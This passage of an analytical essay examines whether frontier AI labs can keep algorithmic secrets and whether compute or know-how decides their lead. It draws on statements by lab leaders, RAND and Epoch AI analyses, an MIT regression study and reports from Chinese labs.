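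Such advantages can disappear as quickly as DeepSeek's 8-bit methods did. Public code for the attention calculation ran slowly on Microsoft's new chips in its exactly repeatable mode, so the engineers wrote their own version, which made each training step 6% faster. They then switched to a new public version, FlashAttention-4, because it was 14% faster than theirs.

A lab cannot buy the tests that define what it wants from a model, the history of which of its own servers have gone wrong, or the habit of checking small-scale results at larger scales, though it can develop that habit. Microsoft went through five generations of its architecture to reach a model it considered comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model from Anthropic, and says it did so without distilling anyone else's model. This suggests that a rich and patient company can build the processes Berhane describes, but that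 even such a company needs several attempts.

Some of this know-how also becomes obsolete with the hardware. The first lab to get new chips is the first to learn their faults, but the manufacturer learns about them too and can fix them for later customers.

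## The view that a simple secret could still be kept

Several people who have run or worked in frontier labs think a short idea can be worth a great deal, and some of them think a careful lab could keep one secret long enough to matter. Against this, if size is what protects knowledge, a short method should be a poor basis for a lead, because an employee can leave with a few lines of code in their head but not with 120 terabytes of text.

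### What a few lines of code are worth

In a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He was asking the US government for help against industrial espionage, and he added that the people trying to steal these secrets "may be succeeding".

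A secret can be worth $100 million and still be far from a decisive advantage. A compute multiplier of 1.2 lets a lab get the same result for a sixth less money, which saves $100 million for a lab that spends $600 million on training. Amodei has written that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers of that size. He has also said that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about fourfold a year. At that pace, a lab that alone had a multiplier of 1.2 would be about seven weeks ahead.

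In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years, the breakthroughs labs were then working on would matter more than a cluster 10 or 100 times as large. For comparison, he guessed that American export controls made computing perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs.

His first argument for this is that algorithmic improvements accumulate. He estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. At that rate, two years of improvements are worth 10 times the compute, and four years are worth 100 times. Followers used to get these improvements too because everyone published, but the leading labs have stopped, so he expected the gaps between labs and between countries to widen. His second argument is that a single discovery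 could give one lab a lasting lead. He thought labs would soon run out of text to train on, after which even a far larger cluster would not produce a better model. Whoever found the way past this "data wall" would have an advantage that others could not match by buying more compute. He had in mind an equivalent of AlphaGo's self-play, in which it improved by playing against itself.

Unlike the data-wall argument, the accumulation argument does not really concern a simple secret, because a lab would get its hundredfold advantage only by keeping four years of large and small improvements to itself while its rivals found none of them. The best test of the data-wall argument so far is outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning, which OpenAI announced a few months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared. Labs could use it to improve their models without more text, as he had hoped, and DeepSeek had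 its own version four months later. Aschenbrenner can reply that he expected American labs to be years ahead only if they stopped leaking. But DeepSeek's researchers describe getting their method to work through their own experiments, which better security at OpenAI would not have stopped.

### Why a short secret might last

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the labs' security was dreadful. Thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, he wrote, and some of them talked at parties. But he thought the secrets could still be protected, because probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. A lab could vet those people and watch them closely.

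His example is quantitative trading firms, which make money from mathematical predictions of prices. People at these firms told him that they could ruin their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms keep their secrets and their advantage. The comparison makes AI labs' secrets look easier to keep than they are, though, because a trading firm never shows anyone its predictions, whereas an AI lab makes money by letting the public use the model it built with its secret.

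Aschenbrenner also retells a Second World War story from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and his results suggested that it would work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so that a chain reaction can continue. His colleague Leo Szilard wanted to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong and concluded that graphite was useless. The German project turned to heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considers the mistake that doomed it.

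The secret was a single number that any good laboratory could have measured. Secrecy mattered because Bothe made an error and had no published figure to check it against. An AI lab that fails with a promising method is in the same position if it does not know that a competitor has succeeded with it. The competitor can keep this protection with almost no effort, but loses it by showing its results.

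Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, now runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that has put research ahead of products. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), Patel asked him why people learn so much more efficiently than AI models do. Sutskever answered that he had many opinions but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". He thinks there is a principle to discover, and that humans are proof that such learning is possible.

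Sutskever also gave a reason a small company might find it. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the current boom in 2012, trained on two chips. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips in any experiment, which he equates to about two current ones. He argues that a company needs enormous clusters to build the best product, but not to convince itself that an idea is right. If so, a few people can find and test an idea, and nobody else there has to know it until the company builds something large.

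Even a small circle can lose a member, as Safe Superintelligence recently had when its co-founder and chief executive left for Meta after Sutskever refused to sell Meta the company. Sutskever attributed the departure to money and pointed out that nobody else had followed.

Sutskever does not claim that his secret would outlast a product. Patel suggested that a release would make it clear to others how to do the same. Sutskever disagreed, but thought it would show them that "something different is possible, and that is information". He recalled that after past advances other companies scrambled, produced something similar after a while, and pushed prices down, and he expects that technical approaches will probably converge again. Patel objected that the first company with a model that learns like a person could put copies of it into every job in the economy and combine what they all learned.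 Sutskever called this a valid argument, though he expects companies to specialise, because rivals will not want to pay to repeat each other's learning. If Patel is right, the secret would have to last only until the leader had built up a store of experience that rivals could not quickly match.

### What makes an idea hard to protect

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND examined this more systematically, consulting 20 experts in AI and security, mostly through a workshop in May 2025. They identified four properties that determine how hard an insight is to protect.

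Size is the most obvious, since a short idea is easier to pass on than a whole training pipeline.

Another factor is how many people need the insight to do their jobs. A small research team may be able to keep a method secret for a time, but once it proves useful and the company wants to use it in a large model, engineers and operations staff have to learn it too.

The form in which an insight is stored also matters, because it determines how a thief would steal it. The same training recipe often exists as code, as an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so a lab has to guard against a thief copying the code, taking the document or getting an inventor to talk. *Situational Awareness* describes a case involving code. According to a US indictment, a Google engineer pasted source files into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to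 a personal account, which helped him escape immediate detection.

The last factor is observability, or how much outsiders can infer from the product. Competitors can partly work out a model's design from its speed and test scores. They could see the central idea of reasoning models as soon as they used one.

The RAND researchers add that how much an insight is worth protecting depends partly on how long it stays valuable. An insight loses its value when a better method replaces it or somebody else discovers it, and a lab can do little about either.

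They conclude that there "does not appear to be a strong correlation" between an insight's strategic value and the ease of defending it. For example, the transformer's attention mechanism changed the whole field, yet a stranger could have learned it by overhearing a phone call. They base this judgement on examples and discussion, since nobody has a list of secrets with their values and leak dates. If they are right, a lab cannot assume that its most valuable knowledge will be too bulky to leak easily.

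The experts rated human weaknesses, such as careless conversation and poor procedures, as highly feasible for every class of adversary to exploit. The RAND researchers therefore emphasise compartmentalisation most, dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. They think a lab might need isolated and shielded buildings, government vetting, limits on its researchers' travel, and perhaps official help to protect an insight from the most capable states. All of these measures would slow research. Aschenbrenner accepts the slowdown, arguing that a country is better off doing research at 90% of full speed and keeping the results than at full speed while others take everything.

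The RAND researchers point out that a stolen recipe is of little direct use without compute, data and engineers, although the thief could sell it to someone who has them. A well-equipped rival may gain more from a stolen recipe than from a stolen model, because it can apply the recipe to every model it trains afterwards.

### How many people can keep a secret

A simple calculation shows why access matters so much. Suppose that every person who knows a secret has the same chance *p* of leaking it in a given year, and that each acts independently. If *n* people know it, the chance that it survives *t* years is

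$$S = (1-p)^{nt}$$

With *p* at 2%, which is an illustration and not an estimate, the results are as follows.

| People who know | Chance that the secret survives a year | Time until a leak is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 3.4 years |
| 50 | 0.36 | 8 months |
| 300 | 0.002 | 6 weeks |

Aschenbrenner's "dozens" would fall near the middle row, where a secret lasts for months. A lab can improve its chances by telling fewer people and choosing more discreet ones. If 300 people know and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking in a year, the secret has a 22% chance of surviving the year, the same as with 75 people at 2% each. But the number of people who know tends to rise, because those who leave the company still know the secret.

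OpenAI's o1 is a rough check on the table's assumptions. Buck Shlegeris estimates in *How useful is the information you get* (2026) that OpenAI kept it secret for ten months, from November 2023 or earlier until September 2024. If 300 people had known about it, each with a 2% yearly chance of leaking, the chance of it staying secret that long would have been about 0.6%. For even odds, each person's yearly chance would have to be below 0.3%. Either far fewer people knew the method or they were more discreet than assumed.

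Another explanation is that the secret leaked in part. Rumours of the project circulated for most of that time, but they did not contain enough information for a competitor to release a similar model first. Leaks are often partial. A rival may hear the general direction without the details, or hear everything and not believe it, and a leak to one rival does not inform the rest. The calculation treats every leak as total, so it overstates how fragile secrets are.

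Other simplifications make secrets look safer than they are. People do not leak independently when a single break-in can expose a document they all use, and an intelligence service will look for the most approachable person rather than an average one.

The largest omission is independent discovery. Suppose five rivals each have a 15% chance of finding the same idea in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.44, and if ten people inside the lab also know the idea, the chance that it stays secret for the year falls to 0.36. Reducing those ten people to one would raise that only to 0.43. If the lab then releases a product that hints at the method, and each rival's chance rises to 50%, the secret has at best about a 3% chance of lasting another year, even if nobody inside leaks it. Once few people know the secret, withholding the product protects it more than tightening security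 further. That would be expensive for a company that depends on sales, but less so for one whose AI systems did much of its research and could use the idea internally.

### How common such secrets are

Whether rivals will soon find the same idea depends on what the undiscovered ideas are like. Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo and colleagues debated this at length online in the autumn of 2021 and later published the discussion. The main opponents were Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about the dangers of AI since long before the current boom.

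Discussing the Wright brothers, Christiano said that small ideas seldom have a big impact without a great deal of further work. He also thought that larger rewards attract more people, so in a big industry others have already looked in the obvious places. The Wrights could get ahead with a small team because the first aeroplanes were worth so little that hardly anyone else worked on them. AI is worth a great deal, so he expected its progress to become smoother as the field grew, and the most powerful AI to come from a giant industry rather than from one invention.

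Yudkowsky agreed that inventions often take a lot of work, but denied that this means $100 billion of work or that competitors will always have something nearly as good beforehand. He said that 20 or 200 people are sometimes enough, and that groups of core researchers often stop benefiting from extra members beyond about 50. He also said that someone with a textbook from the future could build a self-improving AI from an empty file in five person-years. On this view, most of the work in AI makes up for knowledge that nobody has yet.

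Rob Bensinger, who leaned towards Yudkowsky's side, argued that economics cannot settle the matter because how hard something is to build depends on nature. The atomic bomb needed rare materials and a huge project. If the physics had been different, one person might have built it quietly, much as Andrew Wiles spent seven years working in secret on Fermat's Last Theorem. Rohin Shah replied that the history of technology still provides a sensible starting estimate. If about one technology in 20 brings a sudden jump, he would start with a 5% chance of a sudden jump in AI and change it only on specific evidence that general intelligence is as different from today's AI as nuclear physics is from gunpowder.

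Events since then fit Christiano's view better, since the industry has become enormous and rivals have usually matched advances within months. But language models are only one line of research, and their history is weak evidence about a method that nobody has tried.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. He points to the human cortex, which has roughly 100 million repeating units and which he regards as essentially one learning algorithm. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a program that does what it does. Byrnes concludes that at least one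 very powerful learning method remains to be found.

Byrnes guesses that someone who had the method could train a human-level AI on a single gaming chip, though he does not defend this figure in the essay. He also guesses that getting from a system that seems irrelevant to one far beyond human ability would take between 0 and 30 person-years of work. A team of ten would finish five person-years of work in six months, perhaps before anyone outside noticed, but 30 person-years would take the same team three years and give rivals much more time to find out.

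Byrnes responds to the objection that somebody would already have found such a method. He concedes that very profitable breakthroughs seldom go undiscovered for years, but offers some exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original design of Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. This example supports him because it shows that a valuable result can escape many capable people for a long time. But he expects language models to be only useful tools in the search for a new kind of AI. If they prove better than that at finding what people have missed, several labs could find the same method at about the same time.

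Byrnes thinks the dangerous research consists of experiments with toy models, which the researchers publish openly. A small team would still be protected, because nobody with money takes such work seriously until it succeeds. The early doubts about scaling are a mild precedent. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei recalled that in 2019 and 2020 it had seemed unlikely that simple algorithms would keep improving if given more data and compute, and that many people inside and outside OpenAI had doubted it. That doubt gave an advantage to labs that believed the idea, even though others had heard it too.

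Byrnes expects this protection to end abruptly, with tens of thousands of people and groups able to train such systems once the method is known. The lead would be decisive only because a few months would be enough to use it. The argument is weakest where it assumes that the method will do nothing impressive until it is nearly finished. Most inventions work to some degree even in their early versions. A company with a huge cluster could make an inefficient version useful, perhaps in combination with a language model, long before anybody got it to run on one chip, and this would warn its rivals.

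### What an insider knows

If labs had many valuable secrets, people inside them should know much more than people outside. In May 2026, Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to estimate the difference. He imagined a crystal ball that showed him everything he would later learn as an outsider, and asked how many months ahead it would have to see to be as useful as working at a frontier company with an ordinary technical employee's access. His answer was about 2.5 months, and the median answer from the company employees he asked was similar.

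He considers algorithms the least important part of what insiders know. He infers that the leading companies do not have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones even though their makers have less compute and worse data. He ranks the details of safety training higher, followed by early knowledge of what new models can do. OpenAI, for example, finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

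His figure is a guess, and he was asking what would help him make AI safer, not what would help a rival. A training trick that doubles efficiency might be useless for his purpose but worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a competitor. He is also unusually well connected and hears a lot of gossip, so the gap would be wider for most outsiders. And he admits that open-weight developers probably train on the outputs of closed models, which would make their scores overstate how good their own methods are.

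One of Shlegeris's examples suggests that labs can keep a simple secret from the public but not from the companies that could use it. In 2022 Google DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, which imply that labs had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. The rule fits in a sentence and saves a great deal of money. According to Shlegeris, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. They may have worked it out themselves or heard it from one another.

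The writer of a reply to his post makes the same distinction, believing that labs have kept many trade secrets from the wider research community and that much more knowledge flows between labs than from labs to open-source developers. The writer cannot reconcile this with open models being so close behind, and suggests that distillation may explain more of their progress than Shlegeris allows, or that the secrets do not matter much. The writer also points out that people inside a lab may be working on an idea years before the lab knows whether it will succeed, which gives them a head start that release dates do not show.

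Shlegeris warns that the figure may not stay small. In the spring of 2026, competition was forcing companies to release models soon after finishing them. Even Anthropic, which held back its Mythos model, published test results a month after its staff began using it. But a company whose AI systems greatly sped up its own research might feel safely ahead and stop releasing its best models. Gossip could stop as well. Each month of delay would also put outsiders further behind. If research ran ten times as fast, 2.5 months would bring as much progress as 25 months do now. Competitors would see nothing like the graphs OpenAI published with o1, and might not know there was anything to copy.

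## The view that computing power matters more than either kind of knowledge

A lab with no secrets can still build a better model by using more compute. If compute counts for far more than ideas or engineering skill, a rival with enough chips can catch up without knowing the leader's methods, and a leader that runs short of chips will fall behind whatever it knows. Mertens and two colleagues at MIT tested this claim statistically in February 2026. Two months later Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power and progress in AI, reached a similar conclusion by asking how a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute might keep up.

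### How the MIT study works

Mertens and colleagues collected data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025, including each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Most of the scores came from a public leaderboard of open-weight models that Hugging Face used to run, and the researchers added closed models such as OpenAI's from other sources. They worked out each model's training compute with the rule of six operations per parameter per token. Then they fitted this equation:

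$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}=\beta_0+\beta_c\log_{10}c_i+\delta_t+\nu_j+\varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the log-odds of model *i*'s score *y*, after a correction for lucky guesses. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, a score of 73% has 1 and a score of 88% has 2, so equal steps in log-odds bring fewer percentage points as the score nears 100%. On the right, β<sub>0</sub> is a constant, and the other four terms divide up the credit:

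- β<sub>c</sub> log *c* is the effect of the model's training compute *c*.
- δ<sub>t</sub> is the same for every model from period *t* (there are three periods) and stands for progress that all developers share.
- ν<sub>j</sub> is the same for every model from company *j* and stands for what the researchers call "secret sauce".
- ε<sub>i</sub> is whatever remains, which is particular to one model.

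The best fit for β<sub>c</sub> was 0.789, so ten times the compute raises a score's log-odds by about 0.79. The equation can also express any other advantage as an equivalent increase in compute. With compute and developer held equal, models from the last period scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first. Dividing 0.692 by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10<sup>0.877</sup> is 7.5. Over about two years, the progress that everyone shared therefore raised scores as much as using 7.5 times the compute would have.

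Suppose two labs have models that score 50%. One lab finds a secret that improves its model as much as tripling its compute would. Multiplying the base-10 logarithm of 3 (0.477) by 0.789 gives a gain of 0.376 in log-odds, which raises the lab's score to 59%. The other lab finds no secret but trains with ten times the compute, which raises its score to 69%. To match that score, the first lab would also need more than three times its old compute.

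### Where the credit goes

Large companies tend to train large models, so compute and company explain some of the same differences in scores, and the share credited to each depends on which one researchers count first. Suppose that compute alone accounts for 40% of the differences, company alone for 30%, and both together for 50%. Compute is credited with 40% if it is counted first, but only 20% if it is counted after company. A Shapley decomposition averages over every possible order, which gives 30% for compute and 20% for company.

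Across all 809 models, Mertens and colleagues attribute 32% of the differences in scores to compute, 14% to the company that built the model, and a few per cent to shared progress, leaving 47% unexplained. Among 122 models from ten major developers, the share for compute rises to 45%. The share for company ranges from 14% to 34%, depending on which models they include.

The share for compute is much higher at the frontier, because the best models of different years differ enormously in compute. The best model in the study's first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30%, and the best in the last was GPT-4.5, which scored 85%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which alone should have raised the log-odds by 2.9. Shared progress should have added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta 0.3, but the leftover term lowered the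 gain by 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation predicts for its developer, compute and date, while Llama 2 70B did better. In a separate breakdown of each model's score, compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. Results on a mathematics test were similar, though company effects mattered somewhat more.

The result for smaller models was nearly the opposite. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and company secrets and shared progress contributed about equally. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Models that the same company released at about the same time could differ by a factor of 41 (comparing the 90th percentile with the 10th). The researchers conclude that secret sauce exists,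 that it mainly helps companies make small models cheaply, and that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

### Doubts about the compute figures

The 5,000-fold increase depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI has not published. For closed models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they call very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about 60 times lower, but it marks this estimate as imprecise.

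Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, but even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, about a third of the study's figure.

The researchers foresaw this objection and repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates, which left DeepSeek's V3, with a score of 73%, as the best late model. They again found compute to be the main source of progress. But their compute figure for V3, about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>, is what the rule gives if the model uses all 671 billion parameters for every token. V3 uses only 37 billion per token, so the true figure is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or 18 times lower.

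The table applies the study's slope of 0.789 to these alternatives. The last column compares the gain predicted from compute with the actual gain in log-odds since Llama 2 70B.

| Later model and assumed compute (operations) | Increase over Llama 2 70B | Share of the gain due to compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, study's figure: 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 5,000 times | 115% |
| GPT-4.5, if it matched the largest known run: 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 630 times | 87% |
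| GPT-4.5, low outside estimate: 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 80 times | 59% |
| V3, all parameters: 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 80 times | 81% |
| V3, active parameters only: 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 times | 26% |

Compute remains the largest factor in every row for GPT-4.5, but its share of the gain ranges from three-fifths to all of it. For V3, better methods and data account for most of the gain. These corrections are rough because the study probably overcounts other mixture-of-experts models too, and fixing them all would change the slope.

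The slope is also uncertain. It fell from 0.789 to 0.467 when Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the larger models from major developers, the group that matters most for the frontier. Ten times the compute would then lift a score from 50% to 61%, not 69%. In the same fit, shared progress was equivalent to using about 50 times the compute, instead of 7.5 times. With the lower slope, compute accounts for only about two-thirds of the gain, even with the study's own figures for Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

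The choice of starting point also exaggerates the growth. Llama 2 70B was the best early model in the data, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that it used 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 26 times as many as Llama 2 70B. Measured from GPT-4, frontier training compute had grown 3-fold to 24-fold by GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Those models were far better than GPT-4, so labs must have got most of the improvement from something other than a bigger final run.

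### What the equation leaves out

Outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for an exception to this view. The data in Mertens and colleagues' study end in March 2025, two months after R1. They left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. Their formula counts the tokens of text a model was trained on, but not the millions of attempts it makes in reinforcement learning. They report that adding the ten models makes progress at the frontier less dependent on scale, though scale is still the largest factor.

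Epoch AI estimates that the new reasoning techniques let a lab reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a lab could match a model that used $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 and was still better at many useful tasks, including coding. By Epoch AI's estimate, one recipe that can be stated in a sentence produced a larger gain than all the shared progress that the MIT researchers measured over two years.

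People who think compute decides who leads can answer that the comparison should include experiments as well as the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so by that measure GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also expected the saving in training compute to be temporary. Labs were increasing the compute for reasoning training about tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon match the compute for pretraining. After that, further gains would again require more total compute.

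The equation's second gap is that it gives each company one fixed advantage for the whole period, so it captures only part of the effect of a new secret. If a company releases ten models and uses a new method, worth 0.8 in log-odds, only in the last two, its fixed advantage rises by the average, 0.16. The other 0.64 ends up in the leftover term for those two models, together with luck, specialisation and errors in the data. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that changes in a company's advantage end up there.

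The leftover term probably also holds much ordinary know-how. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 770 models descend from 211 base models, and the researchers counted each descendant as having the same compute as its base model. Any difference between two descendants of the same base model must therefore come from what their developers did afterwards, which is the post-training that Schulman called "something of a moat". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that know-how contributes little, but the leftover term also contains noise, so nobody can say how much of the 47% is know-how.

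The study provides little evidence about whether the frontier labs have secret sauce, because its data on them are so limited. Its estimate for OpenAI implies that the company gets about ten times as much out of its compute as a small developer does, but the margin of error runs from a fifth as much to about 550 times as much. The ranges for Anthropic and xAI are similarly wide. The study is good evidence that some companies have secret sauce, but these are mainly makers of small open models.

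Scale also depends on engineering know-how, not just money. Meta's engineers estimate that their fault-tolerant design would get about 1.8 times as much work out of 98,000 chips as the usual methods. If one lab had that design and another with an identical cluster did not, the equation would attribute the whole difference to scale. The data also include only models that finished training, so a company that could not have kept GPT-4.5's training run going would be missing from the sample.

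Know-how also depends on compute. Labs learn what works by running experiments, which use most of their compute, according to Epoch AI. A lab with more chips therefore tends to acquire more know-how. This fits the view that compute matters more, but it also means that a regression on finished models can't cleanly separate the effects of compute and know-how.

### Why new ideas may not close a tenfold gap

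Epoch AI's argument does not depend on the regression. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent more still. To catch up, a lab in MiniMax's position needs improvements that help it much more than they help its rivals. If one lab has 10 units of compute and another has 1, and both learn a trick that triples efficiency, they have the equivalent of 30 and 3, and the gap is still tenfold. An ordinary improvement multiplies efficiency by 1.2, so the smaller lab would need 13 that its rival never learned to close the gap.

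Epoch AI thinks richer labs are more likely to have the better ideas. They can run more experiments, and some inventions, including the transformer, bring larger gains at larger scale. They can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for prices. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. A lab with less compute might still find better ideas by being more inventive. Scarcity pushes labs to save compute, as DeepSeek did with latent attention and GRPO, and a lab with small training runs loses less when a risky idea fails.

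Smaller labs can also hope to catch up by copying larger ones, but larger labs learn from others too. Researchers leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral, while others leave universities for the big labs, and frontier labs read what DeepSeek publishes. Even a lab that understood a competitor's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would move on in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't spare followers the work of finding things out.

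Epoch AI also cites an economic study of ordinary firms, which found that a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other companies working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value is a poor stand-in for compute, but the effect seems too small to make up for losing nine-tenths of a lab's chips. Distillation is the strongest counterargument because only followers gain much from it. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks the gap between leader and follower severalfold without closing it.

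Epoch AI acknowledges that its evidence is limited and that a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could make up for having a tenth of the compute. But it notes that OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, made the reasoning breakthrough. It also warns that a lab short of compute today may not remain so. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, and China may eventually produce enough of its own. The gap could also grow, particularly if labs with more compute can use more AI systems for their own research.

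### What Chinese labs report

Epoch AI supports the idea that the gap is growing by quoting Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, who said in January 2026 that the American lead might be widening. The fuller translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) shows that he gave a reason other than compute. He was telling a Beijing audience not to be misled by the success of China's open models, because most of the best American models are closed. His remark is therefore evidence that outsiders may underestimate the lead, but only weak evidence that compute causes it.

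At the same event, Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. He said American labs put a huge amount of it into research for the next generation, while his own team used most of its compute just to meet existing commitments. He gave a Chinese company a 20% chance of being the world's leading AI lab in three to five years, and called that "already very optimistic". Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the chance was quite high, because Chinese teams quickly reproduce anything that somebody has shown to be possible. But he named the machines that make advanced chips as a main obstacle.

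Moonshot's Kimi K3 seemed to contradict the compute view in July 2026, when DW reported that it rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on important benchmarks. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) took it as a sign that American chip controls could achieve little.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases, expects to need a year or more if it loses all its computing power outside China. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for much of its access to that computing power. If each release still brought the same improvement, a lab that had been keeping pace with the frontier would fall about six months further behind every year.

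This is a prediction from anonymous sources, and a company facing new restrictions may have reasons to stress the harm. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.AI, has had an actual delay, but the cause is less clear. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November and missed the date. One source blamed the delay partly on American labs' better defences against distillation, so part of what Z.AI lacked was access to other labs' models. The same source thought that the chip rule could push the launch into 2027.

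Meanwhile, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, a shortage of chips has pushed its engineers to match models about three or four times as large, which is a large gain but well short of tenfold.

### Labs with similar compute

None of this helps much to predict how the top labs rank. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 3 with 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 13 times as many as Anthropic used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month. By the MIT slope, that should turn a score of 50% into one of 71%. Grok 3 had no such lead, and Epoch AI thinks it was probably inefficient for its size. GPT-4.5 had a similar problem. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered it worse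 at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as a disaster.

Anthropic then had less money for compute than OpenAI, but the gap has been shrinking. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places in Epoch AI's capabilities index that November.

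When rivals have about the same number of chips, the compute terms in the MIT equation cancel out, and any difference in scores must come from what one company knows or from luck. A secret that helps as much as tripling compute would then give a lab a real lead. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the lab without the secret would need about eight months to catch up, if the other lab made no progress.

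## Is a simple recipe enough at large scale?

A working recipe for outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning has been public since January 2025. People who think key advances spread fast take the reasoning models that followed as proof that a recipe is enough for a competent team with chips. Those who think engineering know-how protects a lead reply that the recipe is useful only to labs that already know how to run it. Cheap replications such as TinyZero have shown that it works on a small scale, so the dispute is about what else a lab needs to train a model with hundreds of billions of parameters to repair real software.

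### From one program to several systems

In a small experiment, one program can write the attempts, grade them and update the model on the same few chips. At full size, labs use one system, the sampler, to write the attempts and another, the trainer, to update the parameters. After each update, the trainer has to send the sampler a new copy of the model. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes open software for this kind of training, reports that the default way of sending Kimi K2's trillion parameters took 53 seconds, while direct transfers between chips took 7. But when each system ran on a single machine, the direct method was up to 70% slower than the default, so a team that compared the two at that scale would choose the wrong one for a large cluster.

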